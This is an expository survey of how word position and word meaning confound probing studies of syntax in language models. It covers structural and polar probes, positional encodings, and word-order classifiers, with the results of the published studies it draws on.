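# Word position as a confound in probing and decoding syntax

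## What do probes measure, and why is word position hard to separate from syntax?

Probing is a way to find out what information a language model's internal activity contains. Researchers run sentences through the model, save the vectors it computes on the way to its output, and train a small classifier to predict a linguistic property from those vectors, such as whether a noun is the subject or the object of its verb. If the classifier does well on sentences outside its training data, they usually conclude that the vectors contain information about the property. Neuroscientists do much the same with recordings of brain activity.

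Many published claims that language models represent syntax rest on probing results. But in ordinary English sentences, the subject comes before the object, and most words are close to the words they depend on. A classifier that detects only word order can therefore do well on a test of syntax.

A *representation* is the vector of internal activity that a model or a brain produces for a word or sentence. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. A *decoder* is the same kind of classifier trained on brain recordings, where the vector might hold the signal at each of several hundred sensors around the head. (The phrase "decoder-only transformer" is unrelated and names a network design.) A *sentence vector* is a single vector for a whole sentence, rather than one per word.

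### Training and scoring a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure formally. It starts with a model already trained on a task such as predicting the next word. To build a probe for subjects and objects, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences annotated for grammar through the model without changing its weights, and saves the vector for each noun at one layer. The researcher pairs each vector with its label, "subject" or "object", then trains the probe on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest.

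The most common probe is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, writes it as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the representation, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the resulting scores into a predicted label. With two labels this amounts to a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with subjects on one side and objects on the other. Researchers often keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier might memorise its training set, and then its accuracy would be a fact about the probe and not about the model.

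The meaning of a good score is less settled than the procedure. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken it to show the "quality" of the representations, or the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in them, often without defining these terms. A clearer interpretation, from information theory, is that a probe estimates the mutual information I(z; h) between the property z and the representation h, which is how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about z. This doesn't measure whether the model uses the information, because a representation can contain information that later layers never use. The 2026 review gives the example of leftovers from earlier processing.

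A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low. Some studies compare the score with that of always guessing the most common label. Others train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which often does surprisingly well. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which assign labels at random so that a probe can solve them only by memorising. None of these comparisons removes word position as a confound, because a network with random weights still receives its words in order, and control tasks test only whether the probe can memorise words.

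*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in language models that had appeared by July 2025. Of these, 147 used probes, alone or with other methods, and 85% of the 147 reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen et al. suspect that publication bias raised that figure. Probes succeeded at about the same rate for every syntactic phenomenon, whereas the models' behaviour was clearly better on some phenomena than on others. Probing has become less common since about 2022, which Graichen et al. attribute to growing awareness of its limits through critiques such as Belinkov's.

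### One sentence, measured several ways

A *dependency tree* describes the structure of a sentence such as "The chef chopped the onion" by linking each word except the root to its *head*, the word it depends on. The root is the one word that has no head.

| Word | Ordinal position | Head | Grammatical role | Thematic role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | chef | determiner | none |
| chef | 2 | chopped | subject | agent |
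| chopped | 3 | none (root) | main verb | none |
| the | 4 | onion | determiner | none |
| onion | 5 | chopped | object | patient |

*Ordinal position* is a word's place counted from the start of the sentence. A *grammatical role* is a word's syntactic function, such as subject or object. A *thematic role* is a participant's part in the event, such as agent (the one who acts) or patient (the one acted on). The subject is usually the agent and the object is usually the patient, but this changes in the passive. In "The onion was chopped by the chef", the subject is the onion, which is the patient, and the chef is still the agent.

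Other measurements apply to pairs of words. *Relative order* is which of the two comes first, as "chef" does before "onion". *Linear distance* is the difference between their positions, so "chef" and "onion" are 5 − 2 = 3 apart. *Syntactic distance* is the number of links between them in the tree. One link leads up from "chef" to "chopped" and another leads down to "onion", so their syntactic distance is 2.

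Linear and syntactic distance are equal for four of the sentence's ten word pairs and differ by one for the other six, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.7. The earlier noun is also the subject and the agent. So even in a five-word sentence, most of what the tree contains can be recovered from word position alone.

### Why order and structure agree

English has a more rigid order of subject and object than most languages. *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object* (Levshina, 2021) measured this rigidity in thirty languages, using a million sentences of online news for each. The score is 1 minus the entropy of the two possible orders. It is 1 if the subject always precedes the object (or always follows it) and 0 if the orders are equally common; a language with the subject first 95% of the time would score about 0.71.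 English, French and Indonesian were the most rigid. The Baltic and Finno-Ugric languages and most of the Slavic ones, where word endings help to mark who does what, were the most flexible.

The subject also comes first in most languages. Rios-El-Yazidi and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2026) report in *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* that, of the languages with a dominant order, 14.3% use one other than subject–object–verb or subject–verb–object. Some of these languages still put the subject before the object, as in Welsh (verb–subject–object).

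Linear and syntactic distance agree for a different reason, which is that words that depend on each other tend to stand close together. *On Difficulties of Cross-Lingual Transfer with Order Differences* (2018), a study of automatic parsing, reports that about 39% of dependency links in English join direct neighbours and about 64% reach no further than two words. Word order also helps indicate which word is the head, since the dependent comes first in roughly four out of five links between English neighbours. A typical example is "The chef chopped the onion", where three of the four links join neighbours and the head comes second in all three.

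*Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021) describes a comparison of 37 languages that found shorter dependencies than random word orders would produce, with strong statistical support in every language. *A Reappraisal of Dependency Length Minimization as a Linguistic Universal* gives the usual explanation, which is memory. To connect "ate" with "a mango", a listener has to remember one until the other arrives.

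Word position and syntax match loosely enough to leave some room for separating them. About 36% of syntactic links in English span three words or more. In "The chef who the waiters liked chopped the onion", the subject "chef" is five positions from its verb "chopped" but only one link away, while the neighbouring words "liked" and "chopped" are two links apart. Researchers can collect or write *conflict sentences*, in which position and structure predict different answers. A random sample of text contains relatively few of the sharpest conflicts, so a probe can get them wrong and lose little accuracy.

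### Positional and lexical confounds

A *positional confound* is a correlation between word position and a linguistic label that lets a probe predict the label from position. Its form depends on the probe. A probe given one noun at a time can predict "subject" from a signal that the noun is early in the sentence. A probe given two nouns can use their relative order. A probe of the whole tree, such as a *structural probe* (a linear map trained so that squared distances between the mapped word vectors match syntactic distances), can use the linear distance between words.

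The information-theoretic reading of probing shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose that one can compute a word's position p from its representation h. Then

I(z; h) ≥ I(z; p)

for any property z. Whatever position reveals about grammatical role, the representation reveals at least as much, even if the model has done no grammatical analysis at all. Accuracy above chance then follows from two facts, that position predicts the label and that position is in the vector. One direct way to check the second is a *pairwise word-order classifier*, which predicts from representations which of two words came first in the sentence.

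A *lexical confound* is a different shortcut, in which the probe predicts a word's role from the word itself. With the verb "chop", for example, "chef" is usually the subject and "onion" the object, whatever the word order. Levshina's counts of English nouns in transitive clauses show that some nouns strongly favor one role: "t-shirt" occurred 3 times as subject and 118 times as object, "street" 34 and 466 times, and "hunter" 40 and 22 times.

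In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can tell who did what from word meanings alone. They took the subject, verb and object from naturally occurring sentences, removed the grammatical endings, shuffled the two nouns and asked people which one was the doer. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. People found it easiest when the subject was animate and the object was not ("guys cooked food") and hardest in the reverse case ("shops have owners").

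They then gave the same task to a small neural network that received only standard word vectors for the verb and the two nouns, without their order in the sentence. Its median accuracy was 87% over corpora from 30 languages, and its accuracy on the three English corpora ranged from 82% to 91%. A probe that separates subjects from objects in English with 85% accuracy may therefore have detected only the meanings of the words.

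Controlling for either word meaning or word position leaves the other as a confound. Swapping the nouns in "The chef chopped the onion" gives "The onion chopped the chef", where a guess from word meaning picks the wrong subject but the rule "the earlier noun is the subject" is still right. In "It was the onion that the chef chopped", a guess from word meaning correctly picks the chef, while the order rule wrongly picks the onion. Filling test sentences with implausible or invented words therefore controls for guessing from word meaning but not for position.

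### How position gets into a representation

This matters only if the vectors contain position, which can enter them in several ways. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word) and updates the vectors layer by layer. Information moves between tokens through *attention*, in which each token's vector takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed from one token matches a "key" computed from another.

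This averaging does not depend on word order. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that shuffling the input of a bare attention layer only shuffles its output. "Chef" would get the same vector in "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef", so designers have to supply the order in some other way.

The oldest way to give a transformer word position is to add it to the input. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions. In one, the model learns a separate vector for each position during training. In the other, a fixed formula of sines and cosines generates the vectors. Either way, the input for "chef" is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, e(chef) + p(2). This makes position easy for a linear probe to use,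 because W(e + p) = We + Wp. Position contributes its own term to the probe's score, and training the probe can produce a W that responds to p and barely at all to e. Later layers mix the two vectors further.

Newer models mostly encode relative position inside attention and add nothing to the word vectors. One scheme, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. The dominant scheme is rotary encoding, or RoPE, which *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position before comparing them. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the comparison of a query at m with a key at n works out as

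⟨R(m)q, R(n)k⟩ = qᵀR(n − m)k

so that only the difference n − m matters. By design, then, the comparison contains linear distance and direction but no ordinal position.

In practice, ordinal position still affects attention. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much variance in the attention scores of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models is explained by absolute position beyond what relative offset can explain. The average gain in Llama was about 1.2%, and it was nearly the same on random tokens as on real text, so it does not depend on grammar. In the most affected head of the Mistral model (a head is one of the parallel units of attention in a layer), the gain reached 24%. The effect was concentrated in the first five tokens and had mostly faded after 25, but many sentences used to test probes are no longer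 than that. Most probes use other vectors rather than attention scores, so these percentages do not translate into probe accuracy.

Much of the leak comes from the *causal mask*, which lets each token in a left-to-right model attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the attention weights were equal, the vector at position 1 would average one token and the vector at position 5 would average five, so the first token's share would fall from 1 to 1/5. Haviv and colleagues found that left-to-right models trained without position encodings still carry position information, and they conjecture that the models in effect count a token's predecessors through this averaging. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) adds that language-modelling practitioners knew this before the era of large models but had not formally published the explanation.

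The causal mask makes position recoverable without any learning. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe could recover position from a left-to-right transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and that it did better in networks with more layers. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) found that vectors at neighbouring positions also become similar in such networks, because an average over the first four tokens and an average over the first five have four tokens in common. They counted how often the nearer of two tokens had the more similar vector. In untrained networks, this happened about 50% of the time at the input, which is chance, and at least 97% of the time after one layer of attention. Distances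 between vectors can therefore follow linear distance even in an untrained network.

Researchers disagree about how complete this position signal is. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) suggests that the mask alone produces a bias towards early tokens rather than a full position code. In its experiments, models that had only the mask could learn a pattern at the start of their training sequences but not one at the end. This limitation may not matter much for the confound, because a rough signal of earlier versus later is enough to determine which of two nouns came first.

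Trained models can also encode order in a single dimension. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) found that two Llama 3.1 models use such a code to judge which of two passages came earlier in a novel, and that the code does not depend on the rotary encoding. They fitted their readout of the code on a list of random English nouns, which has an order but no syntax. Their passages were 50 words long and often thousands of words apart, so the result does not directly show how the models track order within a sentence.

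Recurrent networks, which many of the earlier probing studies examined, need no position signal because they read one word at a time. Each new state depends on the previous state and the current word. In a simplified linear version, h(t) = Ah(t−1) + Bx(t), the state after five words is

h(5) = A⁴Bx(1) + A³Bx(2) + A²Bx(3) + ABx(4) + Bx(5)

In the final state, each word's term is multiplied by a power of A that depends on the word's position. The term for "chef" is A³Bx(chef) in the original sentence and Bx(chef) when the nouns trade places. Real recurrent networks are nonlinear, but they have the same nesting, so their final state, which is often used as the sentence vector, depends on word order as well as on the words.

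The studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed tend to use conditions in which the confound is strong. Of the 337 articles, 69% tested English alone. BERT and its variants, which add learned position vectors to the input, accounted for 58% of the results. Probing studies also used naturally occurring sentences more often than controlled ones, and in natural text, word order and syntactic structure mostly coincide. The review's database records whether each probing study recovered syntax and at which layer, but not whether it controlled for position, so the 85% success rate does not distinguish probes that found structure from probes that found word order.

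## How much of a syntax-tree probe's score can linear distance explain?

Most probes test for one property, such as whether a noun is a subject. The structural probe tests for the whole dependency tree, so a high score is relatively strong evidence that a model represents syntax. But much of that score could come from linear distance. To find out how much, researchers have scored a rule that uses only word position and measured how the probe's accuracy changes with the distance between linked words.

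### How the structural probe builds a tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the probe, which consists of a single matrix B. To compare words i and j, a researcher subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the difference by B and takes the squared length of the result:

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring these numbers as close as possible to the syntactic distances T(i, j) in the annotated tree. The loss for a sentence of n words is

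(1/n²) Σ |T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the training.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not determine why. One likely reason is that squared distances can fit any tree exactly. Suppose each link has its own axis, and each word is placed one unit along the axis of every link between it and the root. In "The chef chopped the onion", the root "chopped" is at the origin, "chef" is one unit along one axis and "onion" is one unit along another. The squared distance between the two nouns is 1² + 1² = 2, which is their syntactic distance, while the plain distance is √2.

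Linear distance fits the same formula. Suppose the vector for word i contains a code of i ones followed by zeros. The codes for words i and j differ in |i − j| places, so the squared distance between them is the linear distance. If BERT's learned position vectors are linearly independent, a matrix with enough rows can turn them into this code. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) describes structural probes that target word position, as well as others that target syntax.

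To get a tree for a new sentence, the researcher computes d for every pair of words and builds the *minimum spanning tree* by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The undirected unlabelled attachment score, here called the "link score", is the percentage of true links that appear in this tree, ignoring punctuation and the links' direction and type. A tree over n words has n − 1 links, so every false link takes the place of a true one.

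### What does the neighbour baseline find?

The simplest use of position is to link each word to the next. The sentence "The chef who the waiters liked chopped the onion" has eight true links:

| True link | Linear distance | Does the neighbour rule find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The – chef | 1 | yes |
| chef – chopped | 5 | no |
| chef – liked | 4 | no |
| who – liked | 3 | no |
| the – waiters | 1 | yes |
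| waiters – liked | 1 | yes |
| chopped – onion | 2 | no |
| the – onion | 1 | yes |

The rule gets four of eight, or 50%. It also proposes four false links, such as "liked" to "chopped".

Hewitt and Manning tested the rule on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. They compared it with probes on BERT and on ELMo, an earlier recurrent model:

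| Method | Link score |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to its neighbour | 48.9 |
| Probe on ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Probe on those vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| Probe on ELMo | 77.0 |
| Probe on BERT-base | 79.8 |
| Probe on BERT-large | 82.5 |

The neighbour rule can account for at most 48.9 of the BERT-large probe's 82.5 points, because adjacent links make up 48.9% of the total. Even if the probe finds every adjacent link, its other 33.6 points must come from links that skip at least one word. That is 66% of all such links, and the neighbour rule finds none of them. These figures don't show that position explains 48.9 points and syntax explains the rest, since the probe may find some of the adjacent links by means other than position.

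The neighbour rule is also too weak a baseline. The untrained recurrent layer in the table receives meaningful word vectors in order and mixes them at random, so it has information about word identity and order but has learned no grammar. A probe on this layer scores 59.8, which requires recovering at least 21% of the links between non-adjacent words. Hewitt and Manning examined the resulting trees and found mostly simple departures from the neighbour chain. About 60 is therefore a better estimate than 49 of what a probe can score from words and their order.

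Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, repeated the comparison in eleven languages. In English, the neighbour rule scored 41.5, a BERT with randomised attention layers 57.4 and the trained model 80.1. The neighbour rule does worse here than on the Penn Treebank, at least partly because the study uses a different annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies. This scheme links "to" in "keys to the cabinet" with "cabinet", for example, instead of with its neighbour "keys". Averaged over the eleven languages, the three scores were 47.9, 52.9 and 76.8. The trained model scored highest in Czech, at 83.7, although Czech word order is much freer than English word order.

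Probes of newer left-to-right models beat the neighbour rule by less than probes of BERT do. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) reports peak link scores of 56 to 67 for thirteen models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. If the neighbour rule also scores about 41.5 on that paper's test sentences, the best of these probes finds at least 44% of the non-adjacent links and the weakest at least 25%. The comparison is rough because the test sentences may differ. The causal mask probably lowers the scores, because it keeps each word's vector from drawing on later words, while BERT's vectors draw on the words on both sides.

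### Accuracy falls as linked words move apart

An average score over ordinary text does not show which links the probe misses. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) broke the score down by linear distance, depth in the tree and the predictability of the words. They trained probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which read left to right, and of BERT-large. The training data were 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of text from blogs and other websites. They tested the probes on 1,869 other sentences from the treebank and on 80,000 sentences generated from a small grammar, which let them vary one factor at a time.

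In ordinary text, the probe's accuracy fell with linear distance and with depth, but word predictability made little difference. To isolate linear distance, Diego-Simón and colleagues put adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The subject and verb remain one link apart in the tree, and the sentence has no other noun that the probe could link to the verb by mistake. At a linear distance of three words, accuracy on the subject–verb link had dropped by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The neighbour rule's accuracy would have dropped by the full 1.0 at a distance of two.

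When a second noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to wrongly link the verb to the nearer noun, "cabinet", as well as to its subject, "keys". It also tends to miss the link between the preposition "to" and "cabinet".

The generated sentence "The mouse by the cat moves" shows how attachment errors lower a probe's score. Its five true links are "the" to "mouse", "mouse" to "moves", "cat" to "mouse", "by" to "cat" and "the" to "cat". If the predicted tree links "moves" to both nouns, it can't also link the nouns to each other, because that would form a loop. If it also attaches "by" to the wrong word, at most three of the five links are right. In the left-to-right models, wrong trees outnumbered correct ones even with a single prepositional phrase. BERT-large did somewhat better.

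This error is evidence of a bias towards nearby words, but the probe isn't simply following the neighbour rule, which would link the verb to "cat" and miss "mouse". The probe was also wrong more often when the two nouns matched in number (both singular or both plural) than when they differed. Linear distance is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in error rates.

In centre-embedded sentences, where each clause sits inside another, the linear distance between subject and verb shrinks as depth increases. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the outermost subject and verb are nine positions apart, the middle pair five and the innermost pair one. The probe was most accurate on the innermost clause, even though it is the deepest in the tree, so linear distance mattered more than depth. Depth also had its own effect, since accuracy fell with depth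 in sentences like "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where every subject is next to its verb.

The study's other main result is that the probes recovered true links much more accurately than a linear-distance baseline, for which Diego-Simón and colleagues built trees directly from |i − j| plus a little random noise. The probes also beat trees built from the models' raw vectors without B. The advantage over raw vectors disappeared for very deep links in ordinary text and for the innermost clauses of centre-embedded sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the result for innermost clauses to the subject and verb being adjacent there.

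They also note that the training data are heavily skewed towards links between neighbouring words. A matrix B that handles adjacent pairs well and distant ones badly therefore incurs little training loss.

### The polar probe

The structural probe ignores the type and direction of links. It can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat" because in both sentences each noun is one link from the verb. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, extended the probe to recover both the type and direction of links. The structural probe uses only the length of the difference between two word vectors after multiplication by B. Their *polar probe* uses that length to predict whether a link exists and the direction of the difference vector to predict the link's type.

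To train the direction, they compare pairs of links. For links e and e′, with difference vectors v and v′, the added loss is

(cos(v, v′) − target)²

where the target is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they don't. Links of one type should end up parallel, and links of different types at right angles. The total loss is the structural probe's loss plus ten times the average of this one. To classify a new link, the researcher finds the type whose average vector is most nearly parallel to it, and the sign of the cosine indicates which word is the head.

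When one pair of links shared a type and another pair did not, directions in the polar probe's space identified the matching pair 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the structural probe, 80% for raw vectors and 50% (chance) for a polar probe on an untrained model. When the link, its direction and its type all had to be right, the polar probe scored 70.2 on BERT-large, 62.9 on Llama-2-7B and 60.6 on Mistral-7B. When only the link had to be right, it only matched the structural probe. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) describes the same geometry for graphs of relations between entities.

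In the 2025 tests with adverbs, the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint makes the probe rely less on surface cues, though they did not test this. The constraint could have this effect because a probe that relied only on word order would do badly under it. If B extracted only word order, the vector from "the" to "chef" would be parallel to the vector from "chef" to "chopped", since the dependent comes first in both. But the loss requires a right angle between them, because one link joins an article to its noun and the other joins a subject to its verb.

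The polar probe doesn't remove the positional confound, however, because it could often tell subject links from object links by relative order and word class. The 80% for raw vectors suggests that word class alone helps a lot. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute that figure to clusters of nouns, verbs and other word classes in the model's vector space.

### Which types of link does distance affect?

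In August 2026, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored the structural probe separately for each of 42 types of link in the Penn Treebank. A type's score is the share of its true links that appear in the predicted tree. Links within fixed expressions such as "up to" scored near the top. Links between whole clauses, such as "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", scored near the bottom. A type's frequency did not determine its score.

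Averaged over types, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words and then nearly levelled off. For many types, a straight line in the logarithm of linear distance fits well. Vigneaux and colleagues then predicted each type's score from three properties, giving more weight to common types. For BERT-base the result was

score = 1.045 − 0.252M − 0.082H + 0.163S

M is the mean logarithm of linear distance for that type of link, and S is the standard deviation of that logarithm. H measures the variety of words that serve as head:

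H = −Σ p(x) log₂ Σ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of words x and y, from 0 to 1. If all the heads are near-synonyms, the inner sum is close to 1 and H is close to 0.

With the other two properties fixed, doubling the typical distance lowers the score by about 17 points out of 100, since 0.252 × ln 2 ≈ 0.17. One more bit of variety among the heads lowers the score by about 8 points. More spread raises the score, which Vigneaux and colleagues attribute to there being more short, easy links.

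Together the three properties account for 74% of the variation in score between types of link (R² = 0.736). This is not the share of the probe's accuracy that distance explains, because it covers only differences between types and includes the effect of the variety of the heads, which has nothing to do with position. Types with long distances also tend to join whole clauses, and the regression does not include depth in the tree, so it may attribute to M the effects of other things that make these links hard.

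The effect of distance was similar in all five models that Vigneaux and colleagues tested:

| Model | How the model gets word position | Link score | Coefficient of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | vectors added to the input | 81.5 | −0.252 |
| GPT-2-base | vectors added to the input | 77.6 | −0.218 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | relative position, in attention | 78.8 | −0.226 |
| ModernBERT-base | rotary encoding, in attention | 76.2 | −0.216 |
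| GPT-J-6B | rotary encoding, in attention | 78.3 | −0.193 |

The effect is only slightly weaker, if at all, in models without the position vectors that BERT and GPT-2 add to their input, so the probes are probably not relying mainly on those vectors. The effect that remains without them could still be positional, since causal masks and attention also make neighbouring vectors similar.

Links between a verb and its clausal complement hardly follow the pattern. In "I think he needs cookies", for example, "think" is linked to "needs", the head of its complement clause. These links cover the widest range of distances in the data, but the probe's accuracy on them stays almost flat as distance grows, whereas a probe that simply linked nearby words would miss the long ones.

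Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a model trained on text with shuffled word order. Its link score peaked at 9.3, about what random links would give (a random tree over n words recovers 2/n of the links on average, or 10% for twenty words), and its accuracy was nearly flat over distance. So the scoring method does not by itself produce the decline. The result doesn't help much to explain why accuracy falls in the other models, though, because a score so close to chance has little room to fall.

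### Did the study of clause types match linear distance?

A more direct check is to hold linear distance fixed and see whether the probe's output still changes with syntax. Chen and Chin's study, from May 2026, does this in part. They tested predictions from Noam Chomsky's minimalist programme, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages called *phases*. They trained structural probes on the English Web Treebank and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions:

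| Embedded clause | Example | Positions from "him"/"he" to its verb | Positions from "what" to "him"/"he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 | 4 |
| infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 4 |
| finite | What did she think he ate? | 1 | 4 |

The embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb are one link apart in all three. But in all thirteen models, the probe put them 0.08 to 0.31 further apart in the infinitival question than in the bare one, and 0.10 to 0.29 closer together in the finite question. These changes are modest, since the baseline distance was 2 to 3.

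Linear distance was therefore the same in the bare and finite questions but one position longer in the infinitival question, because of the added "to". A distance shortcut would produce the increase in the infinitival question. As Chen and Chin argue, linear distance can't explain the decrease in the finite question. Grammatical agreement could, though, because only the finite question pairs "he" with a tensed verb.

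They ran another control with "expect" as the main verb in both the finite and infinitival questions ("What did she expect he ate?"). The infinitival distance was again larger in every model, so the choice of main verb doesn't explain the result, but the extra "to" still might. The finite decrease was also less stable, with four of the thirteen models now showing a small increase over the bare question.

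"What" and the embedded subject are four positions apart in all three questions, so the distance between them is a cleaner comparison. In all thirteen models, the probe put these two words 0.10 to 0.50 further apart in the finite question than in the bare one. Linear distance cannot explain this difference either, though the two questions still differ in their main verb and the form of the pronoun.

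Chen and Chin's best evidence comes from an intervention that leaves the words and their order unchanged. While the model processed one question, they replaced its internal vector for the main verb with the vector from a question of another type, such as the vector for "think" in place of the one for "expect". If the probe tracks phases, swapping in a finite-clause verb should increase the probe's distance between "what" and the embedded subject and decrease the distance between that subject and its verb. The reverse swap should do the opposite. All four shifts appeared in eight of the thirteen models. Swapping verbs of the same type had smaller effects with no consistent direction. So in most of these models, the probe's distances depend on the kind of clause the main verb takes, even when linear distance is fixed. Chen and Chin present phase theory as one explanation of the pattern.

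### A shortcut in the probe, or weaker links in the model?

The decline with distance might mean that the probe has learned a shortcut and misses distant links that are present in the vectors. Or the probe might be accurately measuring a weakness in how the model represents distant links.

The polar probe is the best evidence for a shortcut. Both it and the structural probe are linear maps applied to the same layer's vectors, but the polar probe loses less accuracy as adverbs separate the subject from its verb, so the vectors must contain at least some of the information that the structural probe misses. A plausible cause is that the training data are skewed towards neighbouring words. Diego-Simón and colleagues add that if the model encodes syntax in a curved region of its vector space, any linear probe will distort it.

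The model also appears to be partly responsible. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes on deeper layers of BERT were better at recovering distant links. The probes for all layers learn from the same sentences, so the skew alone can't explain the difference between layers. The model seems to compute distant links in deeper layers than near ones.

Full parsers, which can use much more than a linear map, also have trouble with long links. *Graph-to-Graph Transformer for Transition-based Dependency Parsing* (2019) describes longer links as harder for parsers built on BERT, and reports that feeding the partly built tree back into the model helps most with those links. Such parsers also learn from treebanks where most links are short, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between layers. Long sentences are less of a problem than long links. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based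 and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) reports that parsers given BERT's vectors were more accurate on sentences of 31 to 40 words than on those of ten or fewer.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but these studies don't show how much each contributes. Either way, a missed link is poor evidence that the model will get the grammar wrong. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared tree-probe scores from 32 models with the same models' accuracy at distinguishing grammatical sentences from minimally different ungrammatical ones. The probe scores did not predict accuracy. A model whose probe links "are" to "cabinet" may still choose "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

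Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences with more long-distance links. If such a probe recovered distant links as reliably as near ones from the same vectors, the decline in accuracy with distance would be due to the old probe. If accuracy still fell with distance, the cause could be the model or the restriction to a linear map, and a nonlinear probe trained on the same data would help distinguish the two.

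## How does a pairwise word-order classifier work, and what does its accuracy measure?

A pairwise word-order classifier directly tests whether a model's vectors contain word positions, by predicting from the vectors which of two words came first. The neighbour rule's score is no evidence of this, because the rule takes positions straight from the sentence. The classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well it could do from the words alone and how far apart the words in the test pairs were.

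### The original task

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) introduced the task in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* to find out what sentence vectors contain. They compared two kinds. One came from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which they had trained to compress a sentence into a vector and reconstruct the sentence from it. The other was the average of the sentence's word vectors, where each word has the same vector in every sentence.

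For a sentence such as "The chef chopped the onion", they built the training examples as follows:

1. Compute the sentence vector s.
2. Pick two words from the sentence at random, such as "chef" and "onion", and look up their fixed word vectors.
3. Join the three vectors into one input, [s, chef, onion], and label it "yes" because the first of the two words came first in the sentence.
4. Flip the words to get a second input, [s, onion, chef], and label it "no".

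They did this for 150,000 Wikipedia sentences, which gave 300,000 training examples, and kept another 25,000 sentences for tuning and 25,000 for testing. Every pair appears in both orders, so half the labels are "yes" and chance accuracy is 50%. All the sentences came from the text they had used to train the encoders (the models that produce the sentence vectors), because they wanted to test the encoders at their best.

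The classifier was a small neural network with one hidden layer. A linear classifier would not work here. Its score would be u·s + v·x + z·y for sentence vector s and word vectors x and y. Swapping the words leaves u·s unchanged, so the two scores differ by (v − z)·(x − y), which doesn't contain s. It could therefore get both orders right only when the two words alone are enough to give the answer.

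The classifier was right 91% of the time with 1,000-dimensional LSTM vectors and 70% of the time with averaged word vectors. The second result is surprising because an average contains no word order. "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" have the same average.

### Where do the 70% come from?

The likely source is a lexical confound. Some words tend to come before others, as an English article comes before its noun, and the classifier's input includes the two words. It can therefore learn these tendencies and predict the order without using the sentence vector.

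Adi and colleagues tested this explanation by training the classifier on the two word vectors alone. Removing the sentence vector lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points for averaged vectors, to about 67%, but by much more for the LSTM. They suggest that the averaged vectors' extra 3 points come from the other words in the sentence. If an average contains traces of "was" and "by", for instance, the sentence may be passive, which makes "onion" more likely to come before "chef".

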